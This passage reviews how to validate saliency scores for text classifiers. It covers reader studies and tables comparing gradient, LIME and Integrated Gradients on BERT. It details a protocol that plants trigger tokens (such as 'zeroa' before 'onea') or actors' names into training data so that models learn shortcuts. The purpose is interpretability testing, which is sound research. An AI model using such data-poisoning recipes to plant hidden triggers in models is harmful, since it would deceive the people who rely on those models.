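For this reason, the curve for the score must be checked alongside the others. The bars pass this check, since the score predicted ratings about as clearly with bars (F = 321) as in the raw heat map (F = 283), and the two curves had similar shapes. The relationship was less clear in the corrected heat map (F = 114).

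An average can also hide errors that cancel. If half the readers overrated long words and the other half underrated them by the same amount, the curve would be flat although everyone was wrong. Effects can also cancel when two factors interact. In the first study, word frequency had a flat curve of its own but a clear combined effect with word length. The GAMM for the third study has no terms for such interactions, so the flat word-length curve for bars could hide an effect that differs between common and rare words.

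Ratings from 1 to 7 have no correct answers, but researchers could ask questions that do. They could show people two words and ask which has the higher score, or ask them to estimate a word's score as a number. Counting errors separately for long and short words would then measure understanding more directly than checking for a flat curve.

### Planted cues as a test of the scores

Readers can't tell whether the scores are right about the model, and erasure tests are an uncertain guide. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) argues that, for text classifiers, such tests really capture "sensitivity to iterative masking", and that they can separate models by how they react to unnatural inputs. The protocol of Bastings and colleagues avoids this by putting a known cue into the training data. It has six steps:

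1. Choose a type of cue and the tokens that will form it.
2. Copy randomly chosen training texts, insert the tokens at random positions and set the labels as the cue prescribes. Add these texts to the original data, making it 20 per cent larger, and build a test set in which every text contains the cue.
3. Train one model on the original data and another on the mixed data. They should do about equally well on ordinary test texts.
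4. Check that the second model labels almost every text in the cue test set correctly, while the first one does no better than chance.
5. Compute a saliency score for every token in the cue test set with each method.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the cue tokens.

The researchers use two measures for step 6. *Precision* is the share of the cue's tokens that rank in the top *k*, where *k* is the number of tokens in the cue. *Mean rank* is how far down the ranking one must go, on average, to find all the cue's tokens.

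There were three types of cue. The simplest was a single token that determined the label. In the second type, a token determined the label only if another special token was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label. In an example from Bastings and colleagues, a text with the invented token "zeroa" before the invented token "onea" belongs to class 0, regardless of the rest of the review. Some training texts contained only one of the two tokens and kept their original label, so the model had to use both.

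The table shows precision for BERT on the single sentences of SST2 and the full reviews of IMDB.

| Method and setting | SST2, single | SST2, in context | SST2, ordered pair | IMDB, single | IMDB, in context | IMDB, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | .99 | .99 | 1.00 | .99 | .87 | .96 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | .98 | .88 | .77 | .99 | .77 | .71 |
| IG, mask baseline, logit | .71 | .58 | .71 | .99 | .64 | .61 |
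| IG, mask baseline, probability | .48 | .48 | .56 | .80 | .47 | .48 |
| IG, padding baseline, logit | .79 | .27 | .14 | .28 | .47 | .27 |
| IG, zero baseline | .29 | .58 | .31 | .59 | .35 | .50 |

The gradient's L2 norm was the best method throughout, with an especially large lead in mean rank. For the in-context cue on IMDB, finding both tokens required going down an average of 2 places in the ranking with the gradient norm and 109 with the best IG setting. For the older LSTM networks, however, the norm's precision was only about .50 on the two-token cues in SST2 and IMDB, so it typically found one token of the pair. Bastings and colleagues therefore recommend it for BERT but not in general.

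For IG, raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 changed little, but the baseline and the choice between logit and probability mattered a lot. A mask baseline with the logit was usually the best setting. With the zero baseline, IG had exactly the same precision as gradient times input for BERT on all nine combinations of dataset and cue.

This match may come from the rescaling at BERT's input. If the software treats the sum of the word and position vectors as the embedding, moving towards zero only shortens that sum, and the rescaling cancels the change. The model then receives practically the same input all along the path, so averaging the gradients adds no information. That would also explain why switching from logits to probabilities made no difference with a zero baseline.

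These results from 2021 do not show how word length and frequency affect the scores, because all the cues were special tokens that the researchers had added to the vocabulary. Such a token is always a single piece and has never been used in ordinary text.

This may even have helped the gradient norm. In a model that rescales its inputs, a shorter embedding gets a larger gradient. If the new tokens ended up with short embeddings, they would get high gradient norms partly for that reason. Bastings and colleagues do not report the embeddings' lengths, so it is unclear whether their best method would find a long or rare cue word equally well.

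### Later tests

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted more realistic cues, actors' names, in IMDB reviews and trained GPT-2 as a sentiment classifier. One actor appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones.

The names appeared in only 0.3 per cent of the training reviews, but adding the "bad" actor to positive reviews lowered accuracy on them from 84 to 54 per cent. Adding the "good" actor to negative reviews lowered accuracy from 70 to 33 per cent. When the names appeared in 1 per cent of the training data, the model misclassified every review with the opposing actor. Accuracy still fell by 4 points when a name appeared in 0.1 per cent of the reviews and only 80 per cent of its uses were in the matching class.

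To test saliency scores, Eshuijs and colleagues scored the same positive reviews twice, once with the "bad" actor's name and once with a random name of the same gender and length. A good method should give the "bad" actor's name clearly higher absolute scores than the random name. This comparison is fairer than checking whether the actor's name ranks first, because a model can rely on a name and still use the rest of the review.

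IG was worse than LIME at separating the planted names from the random ones at every cue frequency tested. This supports the earlier finding that IG can be weak at revealing planted cues, this time with a different kind of network and real names. The best method overall was Head-based Token Attribution, which finds the parts of the network that push the output towards a label and traces their effect back to the tokens. But Eshuijs and colleagues developed that method themselves after studying how GPT-2 processes these same names, so it had an advantage in this test.

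The study did not include the gradient norm, so it does not test the recommendation for BERT. It compared the sum with the maximum for multi-token names, and the choice had only a minor effect. That result is little evidence about length bias, because the planted and random names were equally long.

*A Multi-Grained Self-Interpretable Symbolic-Neural Model For Single/Multi-Labeled Text Classification* (2023) reused the original protocol with cues of four consecutive tokens, but it tested a self-interpretable model and did not re-examine IG. There is still no standard choice of IG settings in practice. *DBR* (2025), a method for making language models less dependent on misleading cues, identifies the cue words using IG with a zero baseline and the L2 norm. Bastings and colleagues found the zero baseline weak for BERT, but they multiplied and summed the components instead of taking a norm,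 so their result does not directly apply to DBR's settings.

### What a full validation requires

A correction for bias in the scores needs to pass two tests on the model. The first measures how strongly the scores depend on word length and frequency before and after the correction, holding constant how much the model used each word. The regression proposed earlier is one way to do this. After a good correction, the coefficients for length and frequency should be closer to zero, and the scores should still reflect how much the model used each word at least as closely as before.

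The second test uses planted cues of different lengths and frequencies. Developers could plant short and long words, both common and rare, and also vary the number of subword pieces. The classifier should rely equally on all the cues, which developers can check by measuring how often each one overrides the rest of the text. Common words are the hardest to plant. Bastings and colleagues point out that an existing word can serve as a cue only if the training data contain no counterexamples, so if "not" is a negative cue, no positive training text can contain it.

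A correction can equalise results across cues without improving them overall. Suppose raw scores rank a common cue first in 80 per cent of texts and a rare one in 96 per cent. A correction that brings both to 94 per cent has helped overall, but one that brings both to 80 per cent has only made the rare cue harder to find. The test should also score each cue word in a second classifier where it has no special role, as in the comparison with random names, because a correction could otherwise seem to succeed by raising the scores of all common words.

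A correction for bias in how readers interpret the scores needs a third test, with readers whose ratings were not used to fit it. These readers should see new sentences and the kind of scores that the software will display. The researchers should report results for every factor, because a correction can remove the effect of one factor and distort the effect of another. They should also check that ratings still rise and fall with the raw scores.

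Colours adjusted for readers do not have to pass the first test, because the adjustment deliberately makes displayed scores depend on word length. A planted cue may also not appear as the darkest word, which is acceptable if readers still recognize the cue as the most important word.

The table compares the published tests with these requirements.

| Test | Dependence on length and frequency, before and after correction | Planted cues of varied length and frequency | New readers |
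|---|---|---|---|
| Schuff and colleagues, third study | No | No | Yes, with new sentences and IG scores |
| Bastings and colleagues | No | Planted cues, but only special tokens | No |
| Eshuijs and colleagues | No | Planted names, varied only in how often they occurred in training | No |
| Kamp and colleagues | Position and type of token, raw scores only | No | No |

Only the requirement for new readers has a complete test, and the colour correction did poorly on it. None of the eye-tracking studies described earlier tested a correction, so they do not complete the tests of the other requirements.

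The planted-cue test would not need unusual computing resources. Bastings and colleagues used 35 hours on specialized processors for all their experiments, which covered two kinds of network, three datasets and three types of cue. Varying the length and frequency of the cue words would multiply the number of classifiers to train, and each would need several training runs to tell a length effect from chance differences between runs.
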